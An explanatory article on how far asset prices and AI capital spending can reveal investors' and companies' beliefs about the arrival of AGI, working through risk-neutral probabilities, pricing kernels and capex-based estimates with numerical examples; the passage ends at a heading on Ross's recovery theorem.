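# Risk-neutral and real-world probabilities of AGI: what investment and market prices can reveal

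## How does a probability implied by prices differ from a real one?

A risk-neutral probability is calculated from the prices of financial assets. It usually differs from the probability investors assign to the same event, because the price they will pay for an uncertain payoff depends both on how likely it is and on how useful the money would be in the circumstances where they receive it. Most people value a dollar more in a slump than in a boom, so they will pay more today for an asset that pays a dollar in a slump than for one that pays a dollar in a boom, even if they think a slump and a boom are equally likely.

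The difference matters when people use financial markets to estimate the likelihood of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most work that people do with their minds. AGI has no past frequency to estimate from, so markets look like a substitute. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that AGI powerful enough to multiply production tenfold would raise interest rates and the prices of assets that complement AGI, and lower the prices of companies that AGI could replace. If so, interest rates and asset prices can show whether investors believe AGI is coming. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI shares are in a bubble, is more cautious about such prices. It treats AI valuations as payoffs spread over many possible futures, and the weight on each future depends on investors' risk aversion and on how much they would value extra money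 in that future.

### States and state prices

In economics, a *state* is one complete way the world could turn out at a given date. Economists define states so that exactly one will occur. Two coarse states are enough to begin with: AGI has arrived by the end of 2036, or it has not.

Suppose a claim pays one dollar at the end of 2036 if AGI has arrived by then, and nothing otherwise. Its price today is the *state price* of AGI. If that price is 14 cents, and a matching claim that pays one dollar if AGI has not arrived costs 56 cents, a person can buy both for 70 cents and will have a dollar at the end of 2036 whatever happens. A riskless bond that pays one dollar on that date must therefore also cost 70 cents, which implies interest of about 3.6% a year over ten years. If the bond cost 75 cents, traders could sell it, buy the two claims and keep 5 cents without any risk. Economists call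 this kind of riskless profit *arbitrage*, and most of the theory of asset prices starts by assuming that traders quickly eliminate any opportunity for it.

Kenneth Arrow introduced these claims in a paper he read in Paris in 1952. In the English version, *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, Arrow (1964) pointed out that any security is a bundle of such claims. For example, a share that will be worth $300 in one state and $80 in another is 300 claims on the first state and 80 on the second. His model had no interest rate, so a full set of claims, one for each state, had to cost one unit of money. Gerard Debreu then extended the general theory of competitive markets to include claims on goods in particular states, and economists now speak of Arrow–Debreu securities and Arrow–Debreu prices.

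Part of the reason why the AGI claim costs only 14 cents is that the buyer has to wait ten years. Dividing by the price of the bond takes out the effect of waiting, and the result is the risk-neutral probability, written q*:

q* = state price ÷ price of a riskless bond = 0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 20%

The same division gives 80% for the state without AGI. A newspaper might well report these prices as "the market puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20%". Whether any investor believes that depends on a second quantity.

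### From price to belief

Let p stand for the *real-world probability*, the chance that investors actually assign to a state. Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, calls it the natural probability. The *pricing kernel* is the state price divided by p, or the price per unit of probability. Many economists call the same thing the stochastic discount factor. It follows from the definition that

state price = real-world probability × pricing kernel

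This only restates definitions until we know something about the pricing kernel. To give it economic meaning, we ask how much of the claim an investor would choose to hold.

Take an investor who can buy or sell the AGI claim freely at its state price, s₁. One more claim costs her s₁ dollars of consumption today. How much that hurts depends on her *marginal utility*, the value to her of one more dollar of consumption, which is high when she is poor and low when she is rich. If she consumes c today, her marginal utility is u′(c) and the purchase costs her s₁ × u′(c). In return she has a chance p of receiving a dollar in the AGI state, where her consumption will be c₁ and an extra dollar will be worth u′(c₁) to her. She also discounts the future by a factor β, because she would rather consume sooner than later. She will buy more as long as the expected gain is larger than the cost, and sell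 if it is smaller. She stops trading when the two are equal:

s₁ × u′(c) = β × p × u′(c₁)

Dividing both sides by u′(c) gives

s₁ = p × [β u′(c₁) / u′(c)]

The term in brackets is the pricing kernel for the AGI state. It is also the expression that Ross derives for an economy in which one representative investor stands in for everybody. The same steps for the other state, in which AGI has not arrived and she consumes c₀, give a state price of

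s₀ = (1 − p) × [β u′(c₀) / u′(c)]

Now divide the first price by the second. The discount factor β and today's marginal utility u′(c) both drop out. The price of the bond also drops out when q* and 1 − q* replace the two state prices. What remains is a rule about odds:

q* / (1 − q*) = k × p / (1 − p), where k = u′(c₁) / u′(c₀)

The number k is the *marginal-utility ratio*: how much investors value an extra dollar if AGI arrives, relative to how much they value it if AGI does not. The risk-neutral odds are k times the real-world odds. Solving for the belief gives the formula that anyone needs who wants to get from a price back to a probability:

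p = q* / (q* + k(1 − q*))

If AGI would make investors richer, an extra dollar would be worth less to them in that state, so k is below 1 and q* understates the probability they assign to it. If AGI would make them poorer, k is above 1 and q* overstates that probability. QuantEcon's *The Recovery Theorem*, a lecture on Ross's paper, describes the same effect in the stock market, where risk-neutral probabilities give too much weight to bad outcomes and too little to good ones. The two probabilities are equal when k is 1. This happens if investors are indifferent to risk, the case that *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) identifies, or if risk-averse investors expect to consume the same amount with AGI as without it.

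*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) gives the rule for any number of states. The risk-neutral probability of a state is the belief in that state multiplied by marginal utility there, divided by the sum of such products over all states.

Calculating k requires an assumption about how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Economists most often assume *constant relative risk aversion*, under which marginal utility equals consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures risk aversion. With γ = 2, an investor whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar a quarter as much as before, and with γ = 4 only a sixteenth as much. Under this assumption k = (c₁/c₀)^−γ, so it depends only on how much better or worse off investors would be with AGI than without it and on how risk-averse they are.

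### One price, three beliefs

The AGI claim at 14 cents has a q* of 20%, so the risk-neutral odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or one to four. Suppose first that the *marginal investor*, an investor whose own trade-offs set the price, expects to consume twice as much in 2036 with AGI as without it, and has a γ of 2. Then k = 2^−2 = 0.25. Dividing the risk-neutral odds by k gives her real-world odds of 0.25 ÷ 0.25, or one to one, so she believes AGI by 2036 has a 50% chance.

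Suppose instead that AGI would leave her consumption unchanged. Then k = 1 and her belief is the same as the risk-neutral figure, 20%.

Or suppose she expects AGI to cut her consumption by a quarter, perhaps because she lives mainly on a salary, and her γ is 4. Then k = 0.75^−4, or about 3.16. Her odds are 0.25 ÷ 3.16, or about 0.08, so she believes the probability is about 7%.

| Consumption with AGI, relative to no AGI | γ | k | Pricing kernel with AGI | Pricing kernel without AGI | Real-world probability p |
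|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 50% |
| The same | any | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 20% |
| A quarter lower | 4 | 3.16 | 1.91 | 0.60 | 7% |

In every row, the belief multiplied by the kernel comes to 14 cents for the AGI claim and 56 cents for the other. The investor who gives AGI a 50% chance would pay 35 cents for the AGI claim if she cared only about its average payoff, discounted at the riskless rate. She pays 14 cents because the claim pays out when she would already have plenty of money. The investor who gives AGI a 7% chance would pay about 5 cents on the same basis. She pays 14 cents because the claim insures her against being short of money if AGI arrives, much as a householder pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fires.

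The same real-world probability can also produce different risk-neutral probabilities. If all three investors put the chance of AGI at 20%, the risk-neutral probability would be about 6%, 20% or 44%, depending on which of them set the price.

Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the implied belief. If the investor who expects to double her consumption has a γ of 3 instead of 2, k falls to 0.125 and the same price implies a belief of 67% instead of 50%. Economists disagree about the value of γ. Ross notes that estimates for the economy as a whole run from two or three up to 500, depending on the model and the data.

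A change in price doesn't by itself reveal how much beliefs have changed, either. *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2023) describes a person who values a one-dollar claim on some outcome first at 90 cents and later at 10 cents. If a dollar is always worth nine times as much to her in that outcome as in the alternative, her belief has dropped from 50% to about 1%. But she could also have believed 50% all along, while this ratio of marginal utilities fell from 9 to one-ninth. Augenblick and Lazarus think such large swings in the ratio are hard to reconcile with rational behaviour. That seems right for share-index options over short periods, but less obviously so for AGI over ten years, since people could change their minds about who would gain from AGI as well as about when it will come.

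*Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (2013) explains why asking an investor to bet does not get around the problem. The standard ways of using money to elicit a person's beliefs, such as asking at what price she would buy or sell a lottery ticket, reveal her risk-neutral probability, because she takes into account what the winnings would be worth to her. An observer who sees only her choices can explain them equally well with any of a continuous range of pairs of beliefs and utility functions.

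Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2015) make the corresponding point about whole markets in *Misspecified Recovery*. Given any set of beliefs that fits the prices, one can raise the probabilities of some states, lower others so that the total is still one, and adjust the pricing kernel in inverse proportion without changing any prices. Choosing among these sets of beliefs takes further information or assumptions. Ross's paper is known for its claim that one particular set of assumptions is enough.

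### Why the risk-neutral figure still counts as a probability

Mathematically, q* is a probability. Risk-neutral probabilities are never negative, they add up to one over all the states (because a full set of claims is a riskless bond), and the probability of a group of states is the sum of the probabilities of its members. But they need not match how often events happen or how strongly anyone expects them.

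Risk-neutral probabilities also price assets correctly. For example, a share in a chip maker might be worth $300 at the end of 2036 if AGI has arrived and $80 if it has not. The share pays the same as 300 AGI claims at $0.14 each plus 80 no-AGI claims at $0.56 each, so it is worth $86.80. Risk-neutral probabilities give the same price. The average payoff under q* is 0.20 × $300 + 0.80 × $80 = $124, which is $86.80 when discounted at the riskless rate. If the share traded at $80, someone could sell those claims for $86.80, buy the share, and keep the $6.80 difference. The share would cover whatever she owed on the claims in 2036. None of this depends on the real-world probability p, so people who disagree about how likely AGI is can still agree on what the share is worth relative to the claims.

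The two investors will disagree about what the share is likely to earn. The investor who puts AGI at 50% expects an average payoff of $190, a return of about 8% a year. She demands that much because the share pays best when she needs money least. The investor at 7% expects about $96, or roughly 1% a year. That is well below the 3.6% on a riskless bond, but she accepts it because the share also serves as insurance. Risk-neutral probabilities include these adjustments for risk, so under q* every asset has the same expected return as a riskless bond, as if a single investor who did not mind risk had set every price. Borovička and colleagues call this investor "fictitious", and the term "risk-neutral" refers to her.

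Ross and others developed the idea in the 1970s, largely to price options. Harrison and Kreps (1979) then gave it a general mathematical basis in *Martingales and arbitrage in multiperiod securities markets*. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. Under risk-neutral probabilities, asset prices adjusted for interest behave like martingales. Loosely stated, the theory's central result is that a market offers no arbitrage exactly when at least one set of risk-neutral probabilities exists.

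*Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (Chen and Kay, 2026), a review of the field, explains that the set of state prices is unique only if the market is *complete*, meaning that traders can reproduce a claim on every state by combining assets that already trade. In an incomplete market, many sets of state prices fit the observed prices equally well, and theory can give only a range of prices for a claim that traders cannot reproduce.

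### State prices from options, and their absence for AGI

Options give traders a nearly complete set of claims on the level of a share index. A call option gives its holder the right to buy the index at a fixed price, the strike, on a given date. Suppose that calls with strikes of 95, 100 and 105 cost $9.00, $6.00 and $3.60. A trader who buys one call at 95, sells two at 100 and buys one at 105 holds a butterfly spread. It costs $0.60 and pays $5 if the index finishes at 100, less if it finishes further away, and nothing below 95 or above 105. A fifth of the spread therefore costs 12 cents and pays up to $1 if the index finishes close to 100. Similar spreads around other strikes cover the other levels. Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that as the strikes move closer together, this procedure gives the state price for every level of the index and is equivalent to taking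 the second derivative of the call price with respect to the strike.

Breeden (2024), in *Stock Market Insurance Prices, BL Skew, Conditional Marginal Utilities*, applied the method to options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and divided the possible returns over one year into seven states. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic hit the United States, the price of the claim on the worst state, a large fall in the index, reached 63.2% of the total for all seven. Few people would take that as a forecast. Ross discusses a similar puzzle, in which option prices give a 25% fall in a single month a higher risk-neutral probability than the historical record suggests. Either investors think such a fall is more likely than it has been in the past, or they will pay a great deal to insure against it, and the option prices fit both explanations.

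Backus, Chernov and Martin (2008) observe in *Notes on Disasters and Asset Returns* that option prices pin down only the risk-neutral distribution, and that a researcher needs evidence over time to find the true one. A share index such as the S&P 500 supplies that evidence every month. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* uses it to choose the value of γ at which the translated probabilities, over many one-month periods, match what the index went on to do. This approach assumes that one value of γ suits the whole period, but the data can provide evidence against a bad choice.

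We have neither the option prices nor the record for AGI. Options are written on things that have a market price when the option expires, and AGI has none. A very large rise in share prices would be an imperfect proxy for AGI's arrival, because AGI might not cause one and something else might. The options needed to price such a rise would also be at the edge of the market or beyond it. Breeden's data cover strikes from 80% to 120% of the current index and extend no more than twelve months ahead. He declines to extrapolate past the last strike because Litzenberger found at Goldman Sachs in the 1990s that such extrapolations were often far from actual market prices.

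Shares in AI companies are a poor guide to the risk-neutral probability of AGI because each share price combines payoffs from many states. With only two states, the chip maker's share and the riskless bond were enough to work out q*. Suppose instead that there are two AGI states, one in which the chip maker profits and its share is worth $300, and one in which a rival takes the business and the share is worth $20. Without AGI, the share is still worth $80. A share price of $86.80 and a bond price of 70 cents now fit any risk-neutral probability of AGI from just above 20% to just below 100%. The risk-neutral probability that a rival wins is close to zero at the low end of that range, and higher than the chip maker's at the high end. Two prices cannot determine three state prices, and in reality there are far more than three states. A contract that paid out on the arrival of AGI would do better,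 since its price would be a state price, but it would cover only one date and one definition of AGI, and k would still be needed to convert its price into a belief.

### Belief and objective chance

Even if we knew q* and k exactly, we could learn from them only what investors believe. The real-world probability p is "real" in the sense that people hold it and act on it, but it may differ from the objective chance of AGI. Arrow's original model allows for this difference, since each person in it acts on her own subjective probabilities. Borovička and colleagues likewise distinguish investors' beliefs from the probabilities that actually govern events. The two agree under *rational expectations*, the assumption that investors' beliefs are correct given the evidence they have. Economists often adopt this assumption for convenience, and it may be false.

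There may also be no single belief behind the price. The three investors in the table could all trade in the same market on the same day. Their beliefs range from 7% to 50%, but each would be content with a price of 14 cents because their belief multiplied by their marginal utility gives the same figure. The price is not a simple average of their beliefs, and it would stay at 14 cents even if nobody held the middle belief of 20%.

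Evidence from well-established markets gives some reason to doubt that investors' beliefs are accurate. Augenblick and Lazarus found that risk-neutral probabilities from S&P 500 options move much more than they would if investors were rational and their attitude to risk stayed steady. In further tests, the excess movement was closely related to signs that investors overreact to news and had no detectable relation to changes in the price of risk. Investors in these options see the outcome of their forecasts within months and have had decades to learn from their errors. Investors forecasting AGI have had no outcome to learn from, so there is little reason to expect their beliefs to be closer to the objective chance.

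## What does a company's spending on AI reveal about its beliefs?

Companies can predict AGI without spending anything, so their *capital expenditure* (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, seems to be better evidence of what they believe. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects figures, mainly from company filings, for the five American companies that do most of the spending. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

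| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

The 2026 plans date from February to April of that year. Microsoft publishes no annual plan in its filings, so its figure comes from analysts' estimates. In July 2026, Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* reported that Amazon had raised its plan, and SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* reported that Alphabet had raised its to $195–205 billion. These increases bring the total from $755 billion to about $795 billion. The earlier total was already about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the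 peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the companies also spend abroad.

Some of the $155 billion spent in 2022 paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, which have little to do with AI. Companies can also earn back part of what they spend on AI by selling services that don't require AGI. To infer a belief about AGI from the remaining spending, we need to know how managers decide whether a project is worth its cost.

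### The rule for a manager who maximises market value

Suppose a manager wants to make her company worth as much as possible to its shareholders. She is considering a project that costs I dollars today and pays X₁ dollars on some future date if AGI has arrived by then, or X₀ dollars if it hasn't. Like the chip maker's share, the project is a bundle of claims: X₁ claims on the AGI state, at a state price of s₁ each, and X₀ claims on the other state, at s₀ each. It adds to the company's market value if the bundle is worth more than the project costs:

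s₁X₁ + s₀X₀ > I

If B is the price of a riskless bond that pays one dollar on the same date, the rule becomes

B × [q*X₁ + (1 − q*)X₀] > I

The real-world probability p appears in neither version. Suppose the project costs $100 million and investors could buy claims with the same payoffs for $90 million. Shareholders who are certain that AGI is coming would do better to buy the claims and save $10 million, though a manager who is equally certain may still want to build. If the claims instead cost $110 million, even a shareholder who thinks AGI is impossible should want the project, because the company can build it for $100 million and sell its payoffs for $110 million. Shareholders who disagree about AGI can therefore agree on what the manager should do, as long as they can trade the claims.

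*The equity premium implied by production* (Jermann, 2010) derives the same rule for a company with several types of capital and many future dates. The company takes state prices as given and keeps investing in each type of capital until one more dollar buys future payoffs worth one dollar at those prices. Jermann uses probabilities only later, when he divides the state prices by them to get the stochastic discount factor.

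Investors' beliefs affect what the company builds, but only through prices. If investors became more confident that AGI was coming, s₁ would rise and more AI projects would pass the test. The same would happen if investors came to fear that AGI would leave them poor. The manager should build in both cases, so someone who sees only what the company builds can't tell which change in beliefs caused it.

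In practice, no one trades AGI claims, so the manager can't look up s₁. She has to estimate what investors would pay for profits in a world with AGI, and she will probably draw on her own view of how likely that world is. Her spending then reflects both that view and her guess about how much shareholders would value the money in that world.

### One project, many beliefs

Consider a project that costs $100 million and pays off in five years: $500 million with AGI and $50 million without. A riskless bond of the same maturity costs 80 cents per dollar, which implies interest of about 4.6% a year. The project breaks even when

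0.80 × [500q* + 50(1 − q*)] = 100

so q* = 75 ÷ 450, or 16.7%. A company that goes ahead must think that the risk-neutral probability of AGI within five years is at least that high.

We can convert this threshold into a real-world probability using the formula for p in terms of q* and the marginal-utility ratio k. If k is 0.25, as in the case of doubled consumption, the company must believe the probability of AGI is at least 44% to justify the spending. That minimum falls to 17% if k is 1, and to 6% if k is 3.16, as it was for the investor who expected AGI to make her poorer.

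The payoff matters just as much, and outsiders rarely know it. If the project pays $1,000 million with AGI instead of $500 million, the break-even q* falls to 7.9%. The next table shows the break-even real-world probability for three payoffs and the same three values of k.

| Payoff with AGI | Break-even q* | p if k = 0.25 | p if k = 1 | p if k = 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 37.5% | 71% | 37.5% | 16% |
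| $500 million | 16.7% | 44% | 17% | 6% |
| $1,000 million | 7.9% | 26% | 7.9% | 3% |

Spending of $100 million is therefore consistent with thresholds from 3% to 71%. An observer knows only that the company decided to build, not the probability, the payoff or k.

The break-even q* also depends on the payoff without AGI. With an AGI payoff of $500 million, raising the payoff without AGI from $50 million to $100 million would lower q* from 16.7% to about 6%. If the payoff without AGI were $125 million or more, the project would cover its cost even without AGI, and we could infer nothing about AGI from the decision to build. This may be the case for a company that expects enough paying customers for existing AI services to fill its data centres.

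These thresholds are only lower limits, since a company might expect a project it builds to do far better than break even. We can learn more from the size of a building programme. Companies usually take the best projects first, so each further data centre adds less than the one before, and a manager who follows the rule stops when the last one just breaks even. If we knew the payoffs of that last data centre in both states, we could work out q* itself, though we would still need k to find p.

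### How a single discount rate hides the problem

Most people who value projects use a discount rate instead of state prices. They estimate the average payoff with real-world probabilities and discount it at the company's *cost of capital*, the average return that its shareholders and lenders require. This seems to remove k from the problem, because it leaves only p and the payoffs to estimate.

Suppose the company in the example has a cost of capital of 10% a year. At that rate, a project that costs $100 million has to return $161 million on average in five years. With payoffs of $500 million and $50 million, this requires a p of about 25%. An analyst might conclude that the company thinks AGI has at least a 25% chance of arriving within five years.

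But the break-even q* is still 16.7%, and a p of 25% is consistent with it only if k is about 0.61. The analyst has chosen a value of k without noticing. The discount rate that gives the right answer for each of the three values of k used earlier is quite different:

| k | Break-even p | Average payoff | Correct discount rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | $250 million | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | $125 million | 4.6% |
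| 3.16 | 6% | $77 million | −5% |

The rates differ for the same reason that the expected returns on the chip maker's share do. The project is insurance for the investors in the last row, so they accept even an average loss on it, but it adds to the risk that those in the first row face.

A company's usual cost of capital can't reflect this difference. Analysts generally estimate it from the past behavior of the company's shares and debt, when the risks came from recessions, interest rates and competition for customers. Applying it to an AGI project assumes that the AGI payoff is as risky as the company's average dollar of profit. Even a single rate chosen for AGI wouldn't suit every project. With k fixed at 0.25, raising the AGI payoff from $500 million to $1,000 million raises the correct rate from 20% to about 24%, because more of the project's value depends on AGI.

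The analyst could still be right about what the manager believes. If the manager herself discounts every project at 10%, then building this one shows that she puts the chance of AGI at 25% or more, provided the analyst has the payoffs right. That rule would be a poor one for her shareholders, but it would reveal more about her beliefs. So an outsider has to know how the company makes its decisions as well as what it decided.

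*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes a similar difficulty with share prices. An AI share that looks too expensive may be mispriced, or the analyst may have misjudged how investors price its risks. Heavy capex can be interpreted in the same two ways.

### Can companies' choices reveal state prices?

Economists usually try to measure the pricing kernel by observing consumption and assuming a utility function. *Production-based asset pricing* uses companies' production choices instead. A company that maximises its market value responds to state prices, so an economist who knows what the company could have produced may be able to infer those prices from what it chose to produce, without assuming anything about investors' preferences.

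The usual economic model of a company makes this impossible. In that model, a company chooses how much capital to use, and then chance determines how productive the capital will be. Cochrane (2020), in *Rethinking Production under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a farmer who decides how much wheat to plant before she knows the weather. If she plants more, she gets more wheat in both good and bad weather. She can't give up some wheat in good weather to get more in bad weather, so her choice can't show how much more valuable wheat is in one than in the other. It shows only that the whole bundle of payoffs from the last seed planted was worth its cost. The $100 million project has the same limit, since one break-even condition can't determine two state prices.

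Jermann's solution is to look at several types of capital whose payoffs differ from state to state. With two states, two types are enough. Suppose that the company also builds ordinary warehouses, and that the last $100 million it spends on them will pay $110 million with AGI and $128 million without. If the last AI project and the last warehouse both just break even, then

500s₁ + 50s₀ = 100

110s₁ + 128s₀ = 100

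These equations give an s₁ of about 13.3 cents and an s₀ of about 66.7 cents. They add up to the bond price of 80 cents, and q* is again 16.7%. Jermann applied this method to postwar American investment in equipment and structures, with two states in each period. With plausible assumptions about technology, he could match the average level and the variability of both stock market returns and the riskless interest rate. The method needs as many types of capital as there are states. It can also produce negative state prices, which make no economic sense, so he had to restrict his assumptions to rule them out.

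Cochrane takes a different approach and lets the company choose how productive it will be in each state. The farmer could plant some fields that do well in rain and others that do well in drought. Likewise, a technology company could choose between a data centre suited only to training the largest AI models and one that it could also rent out for ordinary computing. Producing more in one state then means producing less in another. The company shifts its output until the gain from a little more in one state equals the loss in the others, which leads to the condition

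pricing kernel in a state ∝ ε^α ÷ θ^(1+α)

Here ε is the productivity the company chose for that state, θ is the productivity it would have had in that state without making a choice, and α measures how hard it is to shift output between states. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

This condition can reveal state prices, but not the probability of AGI. The pricing kernel it gives is the state price divided by a probability, and the probabilities in Cochrane's model are only weights in his description of technology. A farmer's ability to grow wheat in the rain doesn't depend on how likely rain is. If an economist changes the weight on a state and adjusts θ to compensate, the company has the same options and makes the same choice, so that choice can't show which weight is the real probability. Cochrane regards this as an advantage, since he can study asset prices without deciding whose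 beliefs are correct.

Even the state prices are hard to obtain, because we can't observe θ directly. Cochrane illustrates the problem with strawberries. Farmers grow fewer of them in winter, even though the price is higher, because they are harder to grow then. Similarly, an AI company might plan to produce a great deal in the AGI state because its technology would work so well there, even if a dollar were worth little to investors in that state.

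*Production-Based Measures of Risk for Asset Pricing* (Belo, 2009) assumes that θ is related across industries, then estimates the pricing kernel from differences in the growth of prices and output between durable and nondurable goods. The estimated kernel accounts reasonably well for differences in average returns among several groups of shares and among bonds, but not among currencies. The estimates also suggest that companies can shift output between states of the world quite easily.

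Belo had long records of output and prices in good and bad economic times. No such records exist for a world with AGI, so an economist would have to guess what each kind of AI investment would produce in that world. Production-based methods therefore replace assumptions about investors' preferences with assumptions about an unfamiliar technology, and the real-world probability of AGI remains unknown.

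### When a founder decides

The market-value rule assumes that the manager acts for shareholders, but a founder with enough votes to ignore them can act on her own beliefs and preferences. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta.

If the founder can't or won't trade claims on AGI, she will weigh payoffs by her own marginal utility instead of the market's, so her decision will depend on her own probability of AGI and her own k. Suppose that AGI would make her so rich that her k is 0.25, and that she values a guaranteed dollar in five years at 80 cents, the same as the market price. She will build the $100 million project only if she puts the chance of AGI at 44% or more.

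But she may also want things that money doesn't measure, such as being the person who built AGI. If that is worth as much to her as another $500 million in the AGI state, the project is equivalent to the one that pays $1,000 million, and she will build it at a probability of 26%. An observer who ignores this motive will overestimate how likely she thinks AGI is.

The company's share price offers a partial check. If it falls when a founder announces more spending, shareholders may think the extra projects are worth less than they cost. But the price could also fall because the announcement reveals that chips have become more expensive or that a rival is ahead.

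Any company's spending can be a poor guide to its beliefs because other factors also affect it. Rivalry can push spending above what the payoffs would justify for the industry as a whole, while limits on financing can hold it down. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds, can make managers act as if AGI were less likely than they think.

### What Wachter and Wachter infer from capex

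Wachter and Wachter work backwards from capex to the growth that would justify it, rather than estimating a probability of AGI. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector occasionally has a *boom*, a sudden jump in productivity. After a boom, each chip and data centre earns more, so companies want more of them. In the model, the amount of capital they want rises in proportion to productivity.

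They treat capex from 2024 to 2027 as the response to one boom that had already happened. They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace it, the companies owned about $620 billion of such capital before the boom. Spending over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, which has to replace old capital in the first year, expand the stock to its new size, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. If G is the factor by which productivity rose, then

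2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (G − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × G]

and G is about 2.7. A smaller boom would mean that the companies were losing money on their investments, so Wachter and Wachter take this to be the increase in productivity that managers believe in.

Much of the spending in this calculation had not yet happened when Wachter and Wachter published it in June 2026. The plans for 2026 and the estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027 make up three-quarters of the total, and no company had given a formal figure for 2027. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion planned for 2026, G would be about 2.4. They report that G would fall to 2.2 if AI capital lost 15% of its value a year instead of 25%.

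The estimate of G requires no assumption about risk aversion. The model does again take the shortcut of a single discount rate, applying a required return of 15% a year on AI capital in every state, but this rate cancels out as long as it was the same before and after the boom. If the required return instead rose from 15% to 18%, the model's formula for the desired amount of capital implies a G of about 3.0, compared with about 2.2 if it fell to 10%.

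A more serious limitation is the assumption that managers are responding to a boom they are sure has happened, when they may be preparing for one they think might happen. According to the same formula, companies would want as much capital for a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold rise in productivity the following year, or for a 25% chance of a tenfold rise, as they would after a 2.7-fold rise they were sure had happened. As with the $100 million project, capex alone doesn't show whether companies are investing for a likely modest success or an unlikely enormous one.

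Wachter and Wachter include uncertainty about later booms by assuming a 50% chance of a boom in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030, with each boom as large as the first. The table shows what this implies.

| Further booms | Assumed probability | Total addition to GDP from AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 58% |

They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and they note that published forecasts of AGI vary widely. The probabilities in the table are therefore their assumptions, and neither capex nor market prices support them over other values.

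The table also leaves out the kind of AGI some AI companies say they are building. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as the equivalent of 300 million additional workers, and calculate that reaching it would take about three further booms. Their model allows at most two by 2030, so it excludes Amodei's scenario by that date.

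### Where the 7% growth rate comes from

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a boom in the years after 2030. In May 2026 the dividend yield of the S&P 500, its dividends divided by its price, was about 1.06%. In a standard formula, the dividend yield equals the return investors require minus the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. The required return is the riskless interest rate plus the *equity premium*, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares. With a long-term riskless rate of 2.7% after inflation and an assumed premium of 5%, investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. If booms raise productivity 2.7-fold, a 4% chance of one each year produces that average growth rate.

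The resulting 7% is the expected long-run growth rate of the AI sector, which the whole economy approaches only as AI comes to dominate output. It is meant to be a real-world expectation, because adding the equity premium removes the effect of risk from the price. But the premium is an assumption, and it accounts for most of the result. With the same share prices and no premium, the formula gives risk-neutral figures of about 1.6% annual growth and a 1% annual chance of a boom. A premium of 3% would raise these to about 4.6% and 2.7%, and a premium of 7% would raise them to about 8.6% and 5.1%.

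Wachter and Wachter then ask how future booms would affect interest rates and the equity premium. For this they do need a utility function. They assume a single representative investor, separate her attitude to risk from her willingness to move consumption between years, and hold the latter fixed. They consider two extremes, one where AI stays at a fixed share of the economy, such as the 8% it reaches without further booms, and one where AI is already the whole economy. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to a world without AI booms.

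| Risk aversion (γ) | Riskless rate, AI stays at 8% | Equity premium, AI stays at 8% | Riskless rate, AI is everything | Equity premium, AI is everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.21 | +0.01 | +1.95 | +1.72 |
| 3 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.53 | +3.14 |
| 6 | +0.16 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +3.59 |

Wachter and Wachter's main figures are increases of about half a percentage point in the riskless rate and three points in the equity premium when γ is 3 and AI is the whole economy. If AI stays at 8% of the economy, the premium hardly changes.

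The riskless rate rises because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save, but uncertainty about the future makes risk-averse people save more, which offsets part of the rise. The equity premium increases because shares do best in a boom, when investors already have plenty of money. When AI is the whole economy, a boom in this part of the model nearly doubles consumption, so with a γ of 3, the marginal-utility ratio k between a boom and no boom is about 0.14.

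With a γ of 3, the model produces a total equity premium of about 3.5% if AI is the whole economy and about 0.4% if it stays at 8%. Both are below the 5% that Wachter and Wachter assumed to get the 7% growth rate. Putting 3.5% into the dividend formula would reduce expected growth to about 5% a year, and 0.4% would reduce it to about 2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the model's premium applies to a claim on all consumption, while real companies borrow, which makes their shares riskier.

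## How does the Ross recovery theorem claim to separate belief from risk?

Most researchers who try to infer beliefs from prices, including Wachter and Wachter, rely on assumptions about investors' attitude to risk or on evidence from past returns. In a 2011 working paper, the economist Stephen Ross argued that neither is necessary. According to his *recovery theorem*, state prices alone determine both investors' beliefs and their attitude to risk, as long as the economy meets certain conditions.

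### More unknowns than prices

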